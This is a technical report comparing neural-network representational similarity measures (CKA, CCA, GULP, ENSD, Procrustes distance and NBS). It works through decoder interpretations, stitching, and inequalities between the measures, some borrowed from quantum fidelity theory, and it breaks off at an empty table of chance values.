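Many researchers care less about the geometry of representations than about what information can be read from them. They usually test this by training a decoder, a model that predicts some property of the stimuli from a network's activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA also measure how closely the decoders of two networks agree, on average over many random properties.

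### From one target to an average over many

The target z lists the value that the decoder should output for each stimulus, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) for animals versus vehicles. A linear decoder gives each neuron a weight and outputs Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that maximize

zᵀXw/M − ½wᵀG(X)w

The first term grows as the output lines up with the target. The second is a penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit, and the user chooses it through the matrix G(X), which must be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so Xᵀz/M = G(X)w. Solving for w gives

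w = G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz/M  and  Xw = H_X z, where H_X = XG(X)⁻¹Xᵀ/M

H_X is a kernel matrix rescaled by the penalty. The other network's decoder outputs H_Y z, and the decoding similarity for this target is the inner product of the two outputs, zᵀH_X H_Y z.

To cover many tasks, suppose the target values are random, with variance 1 and no correlation between stimuli. The decoding similarity is a sum of terms (H_X H_Y)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ. The average of zᵢzⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal terms remain:

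average decoding similarity = tr(H_X H_Y)

By the same argument, the average squared distance between the two outputs is ‖H_X − H_Y‖_F². Its square root is the average decoding distance.

For networks A and B from the first section, let G be the identity matrix. The decoder on A then outputs 4 times the animal–vehicle target and 1 times the size target, and the decoder on B swaps these factors. Each pattern contributes 4 × 1 to the trace, for a total of 8. The average similarity of each network's decoder with itself is 16 + 1 = 17. The CKA of the two networks is therefore 8/17, or about 0.47.

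### What the penalty means for a readout

Most of the special cases in the paper have the form G(X) = aC_X + bI, where C_X = XᵀX/M is the covariance matrix of the neurons. The penalty then has two parts:

wᵀG(X)w = a‖Xw‖²/M + b‖w‖²

The first part of the penalty limits how active the output is. If the decoder is a neuron in the brain, this activity uses energy. The second part limits the weights, which corresponds to limiting the resources needed to build and maintain strong synapses. A decoder with this penalty multiplies a component with variance v by v/(av + b).

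| Score | a | b | Factor for variance v | Form of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive number | v/b | normalized similarity |
| Mean squared CCA (equal widths) | 1 | 0 | 1 | normalized similarity |
| GULP | 1 | λ | v/(v + λ) | distance |
| Effective number of shared dimensions | 0 | tr C_X² / tr C_X | v/b | unnormalized similarity |

For CKA, the penalty applies only to large weights. Each neuron's weight is its covariance with the target divided by b, and it is not reduced when other neurons duplicate that neuron. In the earlier example with four copies of neuron A2, each copy gets the full weight, so the output for the size target becomes four times as strong and CKA falls.

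The CKA decoder also does not try to match the target's scale, as the fourfold output for the animal–vehicle target shows. Harvey and colleagues justify this with a readout that has a fixed amount of noise, so a stronger output has a better signal-to-noise ratio. Such a readout is plausible for a neuron, but researchers who train decoders on artificial networks normally want accurate predictions, so the CKA decoder is an unusual choice for them.

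CCA doesn't limit the size of the weights, so the decoder is ordinary linear regression. It recovers a component with tiny variance as accurately as one with large variance. On A and B, the two decoders give identical outputs for every target, so the score is 1. But recovering a component with tiny variance takes very large weights, which would also amplify any noise in it.

CKA is a ratio of averages, not the average of the cosines for individual targets, so targets that produce strong outputs count for more. For A and B, the mean cosine between the two outputs over random targets is 0.66, while CKA is 0.47.

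### GULP

Setting a = 1 and b = λ gives ridge regression, which minimizes ‖z − Xw‖²/M + λ‖w‖². *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) had already defined a distance based on the differences between ridge predictions. It first centers each representation and scales its total variance to 1, so that λ has a comparable effect in every network.

GULP is the distance counterpart of Vinod's canonical ridge. Kornblith and colleagues objected to that method. In response, Boix-Adserà and colleagues argue that prediction gives the score a clear meaning, and that an adjustable λ is useful because it shows similarities at different resolutions. The example networks illustrate this. B has both of A's patterns in reverse order of size, while E shares only A's largest.

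| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GULP distance, A to B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| GULP distance, A to E | 1.41 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Under GULP, B is closer to A than E is when λ is below 0.4, as under CCA, but E is closer when λ is above 0.4, as under CKA. GULP still differs from CKA for large λ because the two normalize kernel matrices differently. GULP is then proportional to the Frobenius distance between kernel matrices each scaled to trace 1, whereas CKA scales them to a Frobenius norm of 1.

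Boix-Adserà and colleagues saw a similar transition in 400 fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the distances mainly reflected the rank of the activation matrices. With λ = 10⁻², they grouped the networks by depth, and with λ = 1, they closely resembled CKA distances.

GULP satisfies the triangle inequality because it is an ordinary distance between the matrices H_X and H_Y. For λ above 0, it is zero only if one normalized representation is a rotation or reflection of the other. At λ = 0, it is, like CCA, also unchanged by any other invertible linear transformation of either representation.

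The definition and the formula of GULP do not quite match. Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest root-mean-square difference between the two predictions over all targets with a mean square of at most 1. This maximum is the largest singular value of H_X − H_Y. The formula they derive is instead the Frobenius norm of H_X − H_Y, which combines all the singular values and equals the average decoding distance. The two differ because, in their proof, they move a maximum over targets inside an average over stimuli, which can only raise the result. For A and B at λ = 1, the maximum is 0.28 and the formula gives 0.39. The formula is thus an upper limit on the disagreement for any one target, but often not a tight one.

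They tested whether GULP predicts real differences between decoders on 37 pretrained image classifiers. They gave 5,000 images random numerical labels, fitted a ridge regression to each network's activations, and compared the predictions on 3,000 further images. For every λ they tried, GULP with the same λ tracked the differences in prediction best. This test favors GULP, because uncorrelated random labels are the targets its formula averages over. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, which predicts classes instead of numbers, GULP failed to predict how the decoders would generalize. This limitation matters in practice because many of the decoders that researchers train are classifiers.

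### The effective number of shared dimensions

Giaffar, Rullán Buxó and Aoi (2024), in *The Effective Number of Shared Dimensions Between Paired Datasets*, wanted a count of shared dimensions that takes variance into account. They extended the participation ratio PR, the effective number of dimensions of one representation, to two:

ENSD(X, Y) = PR_X PR_Y tr(K_X K_Y) / (tr K_X tr K_Y)

The ENSD of a network with itself is its participation ratio. If both spectra are flat and the networks share r components exactly, the ENSD is r. The ENSD is at most √(PR_X PR_Y), and dividing it by this maximum gives CKA. Giaffar and colleagues therefore interpret CKA as the fraction of the possible shared dimensionality that two networks share.

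In the decoder framework, the ENSD is the average decoding similarity when the penalty on the weights is proportional to b = tr C_X² / tr C_X. This is an average of the component variances, weighted toward the larger ones. For network A, b = 17/5 = 3.4. Because the penalty scales with the network's own variance, the score does not depend on the scale of the activations. The table of special cases by Harvey and colleagues mistakenly includes an extra factor of 1/M in b, but the equation in their text is correct.

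Tests on synthetic data show how the ENSD differs from the number of statistically significant canonical correlations. When two data sets shared ten dimensions with steeply decaying variance, the CCA count was 10 and the ENSD was 3.4. When they shared only five of those dimensions, the CCA count was 5 regardless of which five, but the ENSD was 3.1 for the five with the most variance and 0.1 for the five with the least.

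The ENSD can exceed the effective dimensionality of either data set, as Giaffar and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not a literal count of dimensions. For example, neuron A1 has one dimension, but its ENSD with all of network A is 1.18.

### Which targets count

All of these equalities assume targets with variance 1 and no correlation between stimuli. Under this assumption, two nearly identical photographs of an elephant are as likely to have opposite labels as a photograph of an elephant and one of a truck. The targets in real tasks are far more restricted. For example, labels for ten object classes span at most nine dimensions after centering, even with thousands of images.

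For other targets, let K_z be the M by M matrix of the averages of zᵢzⱼ. The average decoding similarity becomes

tr(H_X K_z H_Y)

This can change which networks count as similar. Suppose the targets in a set of tasks have 16 times as much variance along the size pattern as along the animal–vehicle and mixed patterns. With the CKA penalty and the usual normalization, the similarity of A and B rises from 0.47 to 0.75, and that of A and E falls from 0.94 to 0.69, so B is now more similar to A than E is. Standard CKA can therefore give a misleading ranking to a researcher who knows which tasks matter.

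Harvey and colleagues suggest drawing smooth targets from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. A length-scale parameter sets how far this similarity extends. As the parameter shrinks to zero, the targets become uncorrelated again. They leave a full investigation of this version to future work, along with the question of whether particular fixed sets of targets would suit some comparisons better.

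One can also look for extreme targets instead of averaging. Among targets of length 1, the highest and lowest decoding similarities are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of

½(H_X H_Y + H_Y H_X)

The symmetrized product appears because zᵀH_X H_Y z equals zᵀH_Y H_X z. When G is the identity, the best case is 4 for A and B and 16 for A and E, and the worst case is 0 for both pairs.

The worst case is never above 0, because a centered network's decoder outputs zero for a target that is the same for every stimulus. It can be negative even when CKA is positive. For example, if two networks each have one neuron with variance 1, and their activations have a correlation of 0.5, their CKA is 0.25. But for a target proportional to the difference between the two activations, the two decoders' outputs are negatively correlated, and the decoding similarity is −0.125. The best-case and worst-case scores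 are unnormalized, so comparing them across pairs of networks requires activations on a common scale.

### Decodable information and the information a network uses

A decoder can show that information is available in a layer, but the rest of the network may not use it. If the later layers of network A give neuron A1 a weight of zero, the network's output cannot depend on the difference between animals and vehicles. An external decoder can still decode that difference, and CKA still gives it the most weight, because the score depends only on the activations. Two networks with equally decodable information may therefore use different parts of it.

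Harvey and colleagues treat decoding accuracy as a possibly imperfect proxy for what a network does. They cite Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found that recurrent networks with different architectures solved the same task with similar dynamics but different representational geometry. They also show that the average decoding distance and the Procrustes distance each bound the other, but the bounds are loose in high dimensions.

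Model stitching comes closer to testing use. It feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another through a simple trainable map, the stitcher, and measures how well the combined model performs. Insulla and colleagues prove a limit on the loss of the combined model. They assume that the stitcher is linear, that the loss is the squared error, and that the output of the later layers changes by at most κ times any change in their input. If L is the loss of the second network on its own, the best stitcher achieves

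stitched loss ≤ (√L + κ√r)²

where r is the variance in the second network's activations that linear regression on the first network's activations leaves unexplained. For example, if L is 0.04, r is 0.01 and κ is 1, the stitched loss is at most 0.09.

The r in this bound depends on the R² of the regression and not on CKA, although Insulla and colleagues describe the result as a bound by kernel alignment. So r can be large even when CKA is high. In the earlier example with a 1/i spectrum and three shared components, CKA is 0.83 but r is 65% of the variance. The bound can also be weak when there are many later layers, because often the only easily available value of κ is the product of the individual layers' constants.

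The theorem allows the later layers to be nonlinear. If the only later layer is a linear output layer, the stitcher can compensate for it. Insulla and colleagues show that the stitched loss is then the best loss a linear layer could reach on the first network's activations, so stitching measures how good the first representation is for the task, regardless of its similarity to the second. They also note that the converse of the bound fails, since two networks can stitch well without being aligned.

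*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) explains why it fails. Usable information is how much a representation can lower the prediction loss of a given family of predictors. If the family consists of the second network's later layers, with or without a stitcher in front, the usable information that the second representation adds to the first equals the increase in loss from stitching, or zero if the loss doesn't increase. Performing a task well requires only the information relevant to that task, whereas aligning two representations also requires them to match in everything else they encode.

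Two networks therefore count as equivalent for a task only if stitching works in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer itself is a suitable stitcher, but the reverse fails if the layer discards information the task needs. Almudévar and Ortega also prove that networks equivalent on a detailed task are equivalent on any coarser version of it, provided the family of predictors can perform the coarsening. They checked this on images with 100 classes in 20 broader groups. Stitching nearly always preserved at least as much of the original accuracy for the groups as for the classes.

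They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models. The probability that stitching kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1 as the share of variance that each layer could reconstruct from the other approached 1. Stitching also often worked well for pairs with low reconstruction scores, so a low score is not evidence that two networks perform differently.

In the fully connected networks, Almudévar and Ortega also compared standard measures with a reconstruction score that allows only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. CKA and RSA tracked it closely (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), and SVCCA less so (0.65). For centered networks of equal width, the exact version of this score is the square of NBS, the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance:

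1 − min ‖Y − cXQ‖_F² / ‖Y‖_F² = NBS²

where c is the scaling factor and Q the rotation or reflection. The close match is therefore mainly evidence that CKA and Procrustes-based similarity vary together in these networks. Almudévar and Ortega themselves call the standard measures empirical proxies for usable information, not strict estimators of it. They compared layers only within the same type of architecture and did not test transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

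## How far CKA and Procrustes distance can disagree

In the fully connected networks that Almudévar and Ortega studied, CKA and a Procrustes-based score rose and fell together, but the formulas do not guarantee this. If either CKA or NBS (the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance) is exactly 0 or 1, the other has the same value. In between, one can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.

### Agreement at 0 and 1

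The numerator of NBS is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, and the numerator of CKA is the sum of their squares. Both sums are 0 exactly when XᵀY = 0, meaning no neuron of one network correlates with any neuron of the other. CCA is 0 under the same condition, because whitening multiplies XᵀY on each side by an invertible matrix, which cannot make a nonzero matrix zero. When XᵀY = 0, the Procrustes distance takes its largest possible value for the given Frobenius norms of X and Y, √(‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F²).

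CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices, so it is 1 exactly when they are proportional. NBS is 1 under the same condition, which holds exactly when a rotation or reflection and a change of scale turn one representation into the other. *Interaction in Quantum Communication Complexity* lists the same property for the fidelity of density matrices, which is 1 only if the matrices are equal. CCA is 1 whenever two representations of equal width have the same span, so networks A and B from the first section score 1 on CCA but 0.47 on CKA and 0.8 on NBS.

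With a fixed set of stimuli, the agreement at 1 also extends to sequences of networks. Harvey and colleagues cite a proof that the Bures distance and the Euclidean distance between kernel matrices define the same topology, so a sequence that approaches a target under one distance also approaches it under the other, though perhaps at a very different rate.

### Converting CKA into NBS

The two scores have the same structure if NBS is squared:

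NBS² = ‖XᵀY‖∗² / (‖K_X‖∗ ‖K_Y‖∗)

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F)

The nuclear norm of a kernel matrix is just its trace. The participation ratio PR of any matrix is its squared nuclear norm divided by its squared Frobenius norm, so dividing the first formula by the second gives

NBS² = CKA × PR(XᵀY) / √(PR(K_X) PR(K_Y))

PR(K_X) and PR(K_Y) are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two networks, and PR(XᵀY) is the effective number of dimensions over which their overlap is spread. NBS² is higher than CKA when the overlap is spread over more dimensions than the networks' own variance, and lower when it is spread over fewer. For networks A and B, PR(XᵀY) is 2 and PR(K_X) and PR(K_Y) are both 1.47, so NBS² is 1.36 times CKA. For A and E, which share only their largest component, PR(XᵀY) is 1 and the factor is 0.68. CKA is 0.47 for A and B and 0.94 for A and E, but NBS² is 0.64 for both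 pairs.

A participation ratio always lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix. The rank of XᵀY cannot exceed the smaller of the ranks r_X and r_Y of the two kernel matrices. Putting the extreme values into the conversion formula gives

CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ NBS² ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) × CKA

Harvey and colleagues derived these limits in 2023 from the inequalities between the two norms. They note that both limits are exact when each network has rank 1. NBS is then the absolute correlation between two single neurons, and CKA is its square. At higher ranks, two networks with flat spectra that share exactly one component still reach the lower limit, but no two networks reach the upper limit. They can come close to it only as both scores approach 0.

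The bounds on NBS are loose for networks of realistic size. At rank 100, the upper bound exceeds 1, the maximum NBS, whenever CKA is above 0.01, so it excludes nothing. When CKA is 1, the lower bound is only 0.1, although NBS must then be 1.

Quantum theory offers an upper limit that uses participation ratios instead of ranks. *An alternative quantum fidelity for mixed states of qudits* (2008) describes a "super-fidelity", which depends only on the inner product of two density matrices and on their purities. The purity of a kernel matrix scaled to trace 1 is 1/PR. In terms of the scores used here, the limit is

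NBS² ≤ CKA / √(PR(K_X) PR(K_Y)) + √((1 − 1/PR(K_X)) (1 − 1/PR(K_Y)))

The right-hand side never exceeds 1, and it is exact when the two networks have only two patterns between them. For A and B, it gives the true value, 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. Networks A and E have three patterns between them, and the limit is 0.96, well above the true value of 0.64.

### Simulations with random matrices

Harvey and colleagues also plotted NBS against CKA for pairs of random 10 by 10 kernel matrices. They drew the square roots of the kernel matrices from Wishart distributions, which generate matrices of the form AAᵀ, where A has random Gaussian entries. In one set of pairs, the two square roots were independent, and A had one column for the first and five for the second. In the other set, the second square root was the first plus another random matrix of the form AAᵀ, with four columns in A. They report that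 the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three, and caution that they may not behave alike in practice.

These simulations cover only part of the possible range. One matrix in every pair has rank 1, so XᵀY also has rank 1 and its participation ratio is 1. The conversion formula then implies that NBS² cannot exceed CKA. The simulations therefore include no pairs like networks A and B, whose overlap is spread over several dimensions.

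Physicists have made similar comparisons for density matrices. *Quantum fidelity measures for mixed states* (2018) compared a family of fidelities based on different norms and found that the standard one, which corresponds to NBS, gave the highest average values for random density matrices. The version based on the Frobenius norm, which is similar to CKA but has a different divisor, seemed less biased toward high values.

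### Two pairs that CKA and NBS rank in opposite order

CKA and Procrustes distance can rank two pairs of networks in opposite orders, as the invented pairs A and B show. These pairs are unrelated to networks A and B, and the arithmetic is original to this report. The two networks in each pair have identical spectra. They share some components exactly, and their remaining components are private, meaning that they don't overlap with anything in the other network. "Variance" here means an eigenvalue of K.

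| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | 1 with variance 10 | 90 with variance 1 |
| Private components in each network | 10 with variance 1 | 1 with variance 10 |
| CKA | 100/110 = 0.91 | 90/190 = 0.47 |
| NBS | 10/20 = 0.50 | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1/11 = 0.09 | 90/91 = 0.99 |

Pair A is more similar than pair B by CKA, but less similar by NBS and CCA. For networks of this kind, each score is the shared fraction of a total: the sum of squared variances for CKA, the sum of variances for NBS, and the number of components for CCA. The one large component therefore determines the CKA score in both pairs, though it makes up half of the variance in pair A and only a tenth in pair B. NBS also equals the R² of linear regression here, because regression recovers only the shared variance.

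Given the CKA scores, the rank envelope allows any NBS from 0.29 to 1 for pair A and from 0.07 to 1 for pair B. These ranges overlap, so they don't determine which pair has the higher NBS.

More components make the disagreement larger. Suppose the large component has variance 1,000 and there are 10,000 small ones with variance 1. If the networks share only the large component, CKA is 0.99 and NBS is 0.09. If they share all the small ones instead, CKA is 0.01 and NBS is 0.91. Without a restriction on the number of components or the shape of the spectrum, a high value of one score doesn't rule out a value near 0 for the other, unless the high value is exactly 1.

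### Bounds through square-root kernels

Applying the CKA formula to the square roots of the two kernel matrices, K_X^½ and K_Y^½, gives a score S that is much closer to NBS:

S = tr(K_X^½ K_Y^½) / √(tr K_X tr K_Y)

To see why, we can treat K_X^½ as a representation with one neuron per stimulus. Its kernel matrix is K_X^½ K_X^½ = K_X, so it is a rotated version of X (after padding with zeros if necessary). Likewise, K_Y^½ is a rotated version of Y. By Uhlmann's theorem, the numerator of NBS is the largest overlap between K_X^½ and K_Y^½ that any rotation can achieve. The numerator of S is their overlap without further rotation, so S cannot exceed NBS. The two are equal if the kernel matrices commute, which means that they have a common set of patterns. The kernel matrices commute for pairs A and B and for all the small example networks.

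Harvey and colleagues combined this with an upper limit, NBS ≤ √(1 − (1 − S)²), which they derived from the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality. A tighter one was already available. In quantum theory, S is known as the "pretty good fidelity", and *Pretty good measures in quantum information theory* (2016) proves that

S ≤ NBS ≤ √S

*Relations between different quantum Rényi divergences* (2020) contains the same result. When S is 0.5, the upper limit is 0.71, compared with 0.87 from the formula of Harvey and colleagues.

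The upper limit also has a short proof. Scale both kernel matrices to trace 1. NBS is then the nuclear norm of K_X^½ K_Y^½, which one can split into three factors:

K_X^½ K_Y^½ = K_X^¼ (K_X^¼ K_Y^¼) K_Y^¼

Hölder's inequality for matrices bounds the nuclear norm of such a product by √S. The outer factors each contribute the fourth root of a trace, which is 1, and the middle factor contributes its Frobenius norm, which is √S. Two single neurons reach this bound, because NBS is then the absolute correlation and S is its square.

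NBS and S therefore never differ by more than 0.25, however many neurons there are. Any gap between NBS and CKA larger than 0.25 must come from the spectra, since CKA uses the eigenvalues of K where S uses their square roots. If both networks have flat spectra, K^½ is proportional to K, so S equals CKA, and NBS lies between CKA and its square root. Whitened networks have flat spectra, so at equal width the mean canonical correlation always lies between the mean squared CCA and its square root.

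### Procrustes distance and average decoding distance

In 2024, Harvey and colleagues related Procrustes distance to the average decoding distance from the previous section, D = ‖H_X − H_Y‖_F, where H_X and H_Y are the kernel matrices rescaled by the decoder's penalty. Let P be the Procrustes distance between representations rescaled in the same way, so that their kernel matrices are H_X and H_Y. Write α and β for the traces of the two matrices and R for the participation ratio of H_X − H_Y. The bounds are

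(α + β) − √((α + β)² − R D²) ≤ P² ≤ √R × D

Both come from the nuclear norm of the difference, T = ‖H_X − H_Y‖∗, which equals √R × D by the definition of the participation ratio.

For the upper limit, rotating the square roots H_X^½ and H_Y^½ into the best alignment cannot increase the distance between them, so P² ≤ ‖H_X^½ − H_Y^½‖_F². The right-hand side is at most T by the Powers–Størmer inequality. For single nonnegative numbers, that inequality is (√a − √b)² ≤ |a − b|, which holds because |√a − √b| ≤ √a + √b.

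The lower limit is a version of the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality for matrices with any trace. Align the two representations and write the activations of each as one long vector, x and y. The matrix xxᵀ − yyᵀ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and its nuclear norm is √((α + β)² − 4F²), where F is the fidelity. Summing over neurons turns xxᵀ into H_X and yyᵀ into H_Y, and this step (the partial trace) cannot increase the nuclear norm. Therefore

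T ≤ √((α + β)² − 4F²)

Replacing 2F by α + β − P² and solving for P² gives the lower limit. It is exact when both matrices have rank 1.

If both traces are 1, P runs from 0 to √2 and D from 0 to 2/√R. R is then at least 2, because the eigenvalues of the difference sum to zero. The positive eigenvalues therefore add up to T/2, as do the absolute values of the negative ones. The squares of all the eigenvalues then sum to at most 2(T/2)² = T²/2, and R is T² divided by that sum.

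Harvey and colleagues compared the bounds with random 50 by 50 matrices of several kinds, including rank-1 matrices, matrices with added noise and matrices with a common set of patterns. When R was small, a small decoding distance came with a small Procrustes distance. As R increased, the Procrustes distance could be large even when the decoding distance was fairly small.

When the kernel matrices have trace 1, pairs A and B both meet the upper limit exactly. In pair A, the difference between the kernel matrices has 20 eigenvalues of ±0.05, so T is 1, R is 20 and P² is 1. In pair B, the difference has two eigenvalues of ±0.1, so T is 0.2, R is 2 and P² is 0.2. The Powers–Størmer inequality holds with equality for these pairs because each component either has the same variance in both networks or is missing from one of them.

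### Whether Procrustes distance is stricter

Harvey and colleagues conclude that Procrustes distance is a stricter notion of dissimilarity than average decoding distance. Solving the lower bound for D shows what they mean. With traces of 1,

D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

A small Procrustes distance therefore implies a small decoding distance, but the converse holds only if R is small. For example, two networks with nothing in common, each with 50 components of equal variance, have the maximum Procrustes distance, √2, but a decoding distance of only 0.2. Pair A has a larger decoding distance, 0.22, even though its networks share their largest component.

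This strictness does not explain why CKA reverses the ranking of pairs A and B. The next table gives both distances under three ways of scaling the kernel matrices. Without scaling, the decoding distance is ‖K_X − K_Y‖_F.

| Scaling | Procrustes, pair A | Procrustes, pair B | Decoding, pair A | Decoding, pair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| Trace 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
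| Frobenius norm 1 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

At trace 1, pair B is closer by both distances. At Frobenius norm 1, the decoding distance is √(2 − 2 CKA), by which pair A is closer. CKA reverses the ranking because it divides by the Frobenius norm. If the activations are unscaled, Procrustes distance is the same for both pairs because every network has a private variance of 10. A ranking by unscaled Procrustes distance can therefore differ from one by NBS.

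Scaling to trace 1 makes the average squared length of a decoder's output 1/PR, so networks with many dimensions have small outputs, and the differences between small outputs are small. The average squared length is 0.275 for each network in pair A and 0.019 for each in pair B. The average squared difference between the two networks' outputs is 0.05 in pair A and 0.02 in pair B. In pair B, the difference is slightly larger than the squared length of the outputs themselves. CKA measures the difference relative to that squared length, so it gives pair B the lower score.

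The paper presents its result as a formal version of Cloos and colleagues' finding that high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA in practical settings. The bounds support this for the decoding distance at fixed traces, but not for CKA itself. In the earlier example with 10,000 shared components, NBS is 0.91 and CKA is 0.01. Either score can be high when the other is low, so neither is stricter for all pairs of networks.

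### What a CKA close to 1 guarantees

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi prove a one-way guarantee. If linear CKA is close enough to 1, then a rotation and a single change of scale bring one network's activations close to the other's. Let c be the CKA of X and Y, and let X be the narrower network. Choose the scale τ so that τ²K_X has the same Frobenius norm as K_Y. Then some rotation Q, which embeds X in the space of Y, satisfies

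‖Y − τXQ‖_F² ≤ √(2r(1 − c)) × ‖K_Y‖_F

where r is the rank of K_Y − τ²K_X, which is at most the total number of neurons in both networks. Yamins and Nayebi state the result for the root-mean-square error over the stimuli, where the constant is (2r)^¼ and the error falls with the fourth root of 1 − c.

The proof is similar to that of the upper limit on Procrustes distance above. Once the kernel matrices have the same Frobenius norm, the squared Frobenius distance between them is 2(1 − c)‖K_Y‖_F². The nuclear norm of their difference is at most √r times the Frobenius distance and, by the Powers–Størmer inequality, at least the squared Procrustes distance.

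Pairs A and B show that the constant cannot be improved in general. In pair A, c is 10/11 and r is 20, so the right-hand side is √(40/11) × √110 = 20, which equals the squared distance. In pair B, r is 2 and both sides are again 20.

They also show how close to 1 CKA has to be. Dividing the bound by the total variance of Y gives a relative squared error of at most

√(2r(1 − c) / PR(K_Y))

For pair A this is 1, so a CKA of 0.91 is compatible with an error as large as Y's entire variance. With the same r and participation ratio, CKA would have to exceed 0.999 to guarantee an error below 10%. For two layers of 512 neurons with a participation ratio of 16, where r can be as high as 1,024, it would have to exceed 0.9999. These are worst cases, and the actual error can be much smaller.

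The square root in the bound comes from small components. If one network has a component with variance ε that the other lacks, the kernel matrices differ by ε but the activations differ by √ε, which is much larger when ε is small. Yamins and Nayebi show that if the ranks are fixed and the nonzero eigenvalues stay above some minimum, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1 − c rather than √(1 − c). They give no numerical constant for this case.

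A rotation with a change of scale is one of the maps that linear regression can choose, so the same bound limits 1 − R². The guarantee does not work in reverse. For any number M, Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network's activations are an exact linear function of the other's, yet

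CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

which approaches 0 as M grows. At M = 10, CKA is 0.20. NBS also falls, but more slowly. It is 2√M / (M + 1), or 0.57 at M = 10. Networks A and B from the first section correspond to M = 4, because their variances have a ratio of 4 to 1 in opposite orders.

The guarantee also requires a linear kernel. With a nonlinear kernel, even a CKA of 1 does not imply that a linear map relates the original activations.

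### Minimal networks on hard tasks

The bound on Procrustes error is part of a larger argument by Yamins and Nayebi that the choice of metric does not really matter for networks that solve hard tasks without redundant parts. They suggest that neuroscientists stop looking for the right metric for comparing brains and models, since the issue is "a bit moot".

Their first theorem compares two consecutive layers in each of two networks. It assumes that, at both layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns the inputs of one network's neurons into the inputs of the other's. Between the layers, each neuron applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with 0. This puts a kink in the neuron's output where its input crosses 0. An affine map that loses no information cannot remove the kink, so the networks can match at the second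 layer only if their kinks coincide. The neurons must therefore match one to one, apart from their order and scale. A match under a comparison that allows any affine map would then imply a match under the much stricter comparison of individual neurons.

The theorem covers only neurons whose nonlinearity affects the task. If solving the task to a given accuracy takes at least m such neurons in a layer of d, the matched fraction is at least m/d. For example, if the task needs 128 such neurons in a layer of 512, the theorem guarantees a match for at least a quarter of the layer's neurons. The task has to be hard in the sense that it needs many such neurons relative to the layer's width.

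A second theorem explains why the layers would match. If two networks match at their last layer, the match spreads backward to the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. This requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no two neurons do the same job. It can also fail for a set of weights that has zero volume among all possible weights. Training does not choose weights uniformly, so it could still favor that set. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would, and leave the question to future work.

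For networks that match only approximately, the guarantee weakens with depth. At each step backward, the error can grow by a layer-dependent factor L, and the bound on the squared error contains the product of the squares of these factors. If L were 2 at each of five layers, the squared error could grow 1,024-fold. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the factors for any real architecture. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in practice, because larger models keep improving when they also get more data and computing power, and they propose pruning experiments to measure m/d.

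Even under all these assumptions, the theorems do not make CKA and Procrustes distance interchangeable. They show that a good affine fit implies matching neurons, but both measures also depend on how strongly each neuron responds. Minimality rules out duplicate neurons but does not fix the scale of a ReLU neuron. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights quadruples the neuron's variance without changing the network's output. Two minimal networks can therefore compute the same function with the same features and still have a low CKA.

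Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge this, and extend their theorems only to the corrected versions of CKA and RSA, which ignore scale and redundant features. They also predict that for networks trained on hard tasks, ridge regression will track behavior more closely than uncorrected RSA or CKA. If so, the choice of metric would still affect comparisons that use the uncorrected measures.

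## What limited samples and noise do to the equalities

The exact equalities hold however few stimuli the tables contain and however noisy the recordings are. Centered RSA therefore has the same sampling error as CKA, and Bures distance has the same error as Procrustes distance. The equalities don't establish how close a score is to the value unlimited data would give. Measures that are related but not equal, such as CKA, CCA and NBS (the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance), can differ greatly in how close they come to that value.

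### Scores for unrelated networks

Suppose that all the entries of X and Y are independent random numbers from one normal distribution, so the networks have nothing in common. With unlimited stimuli, CKA, CCA and NBS would all be 0. With only M stimuli, some neurons of one network correlate with neurons of the other by accident. Each entry of XᵀY then has an average square of M − 1, so the numerator of CKA averages (M − 1)N_X N_Y. Dividing by the typical size of the denominator gives

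expected CKA ≈ √(N_X / (N_X + M)) × √(N_Y / (N_Y + M))

For networks of equal width this is N/(N + M), or 0.91 for 1,000 neurons and 100 stimuli.

The mean squared CCA of unrelated networks averages N/(M − 1), where M is the number of stimuli and N is the number of neurons in the wider network. It reaches 1 once N is M − 1, because the wider network can then span all centered patterns. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that mean CCA peaks when the width is close to the number of stimuli and then falls in proportion to M/N. The score falls this way if one divides by the number of neurons, since at most M − 1 canonical correlations can be nonzero. Dividing by the rank keeps the score at 1.

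NBS sums the singular values of XᵀY without squaring them, so small accidental correlations count for more. When N is much smaller than M, the chance value of NBS is about 0.85√(N/M). The table gives approximate chance values for two unrelated networks with 100 neurons each.

| Stimuli | CKA | Mean squared CCA | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
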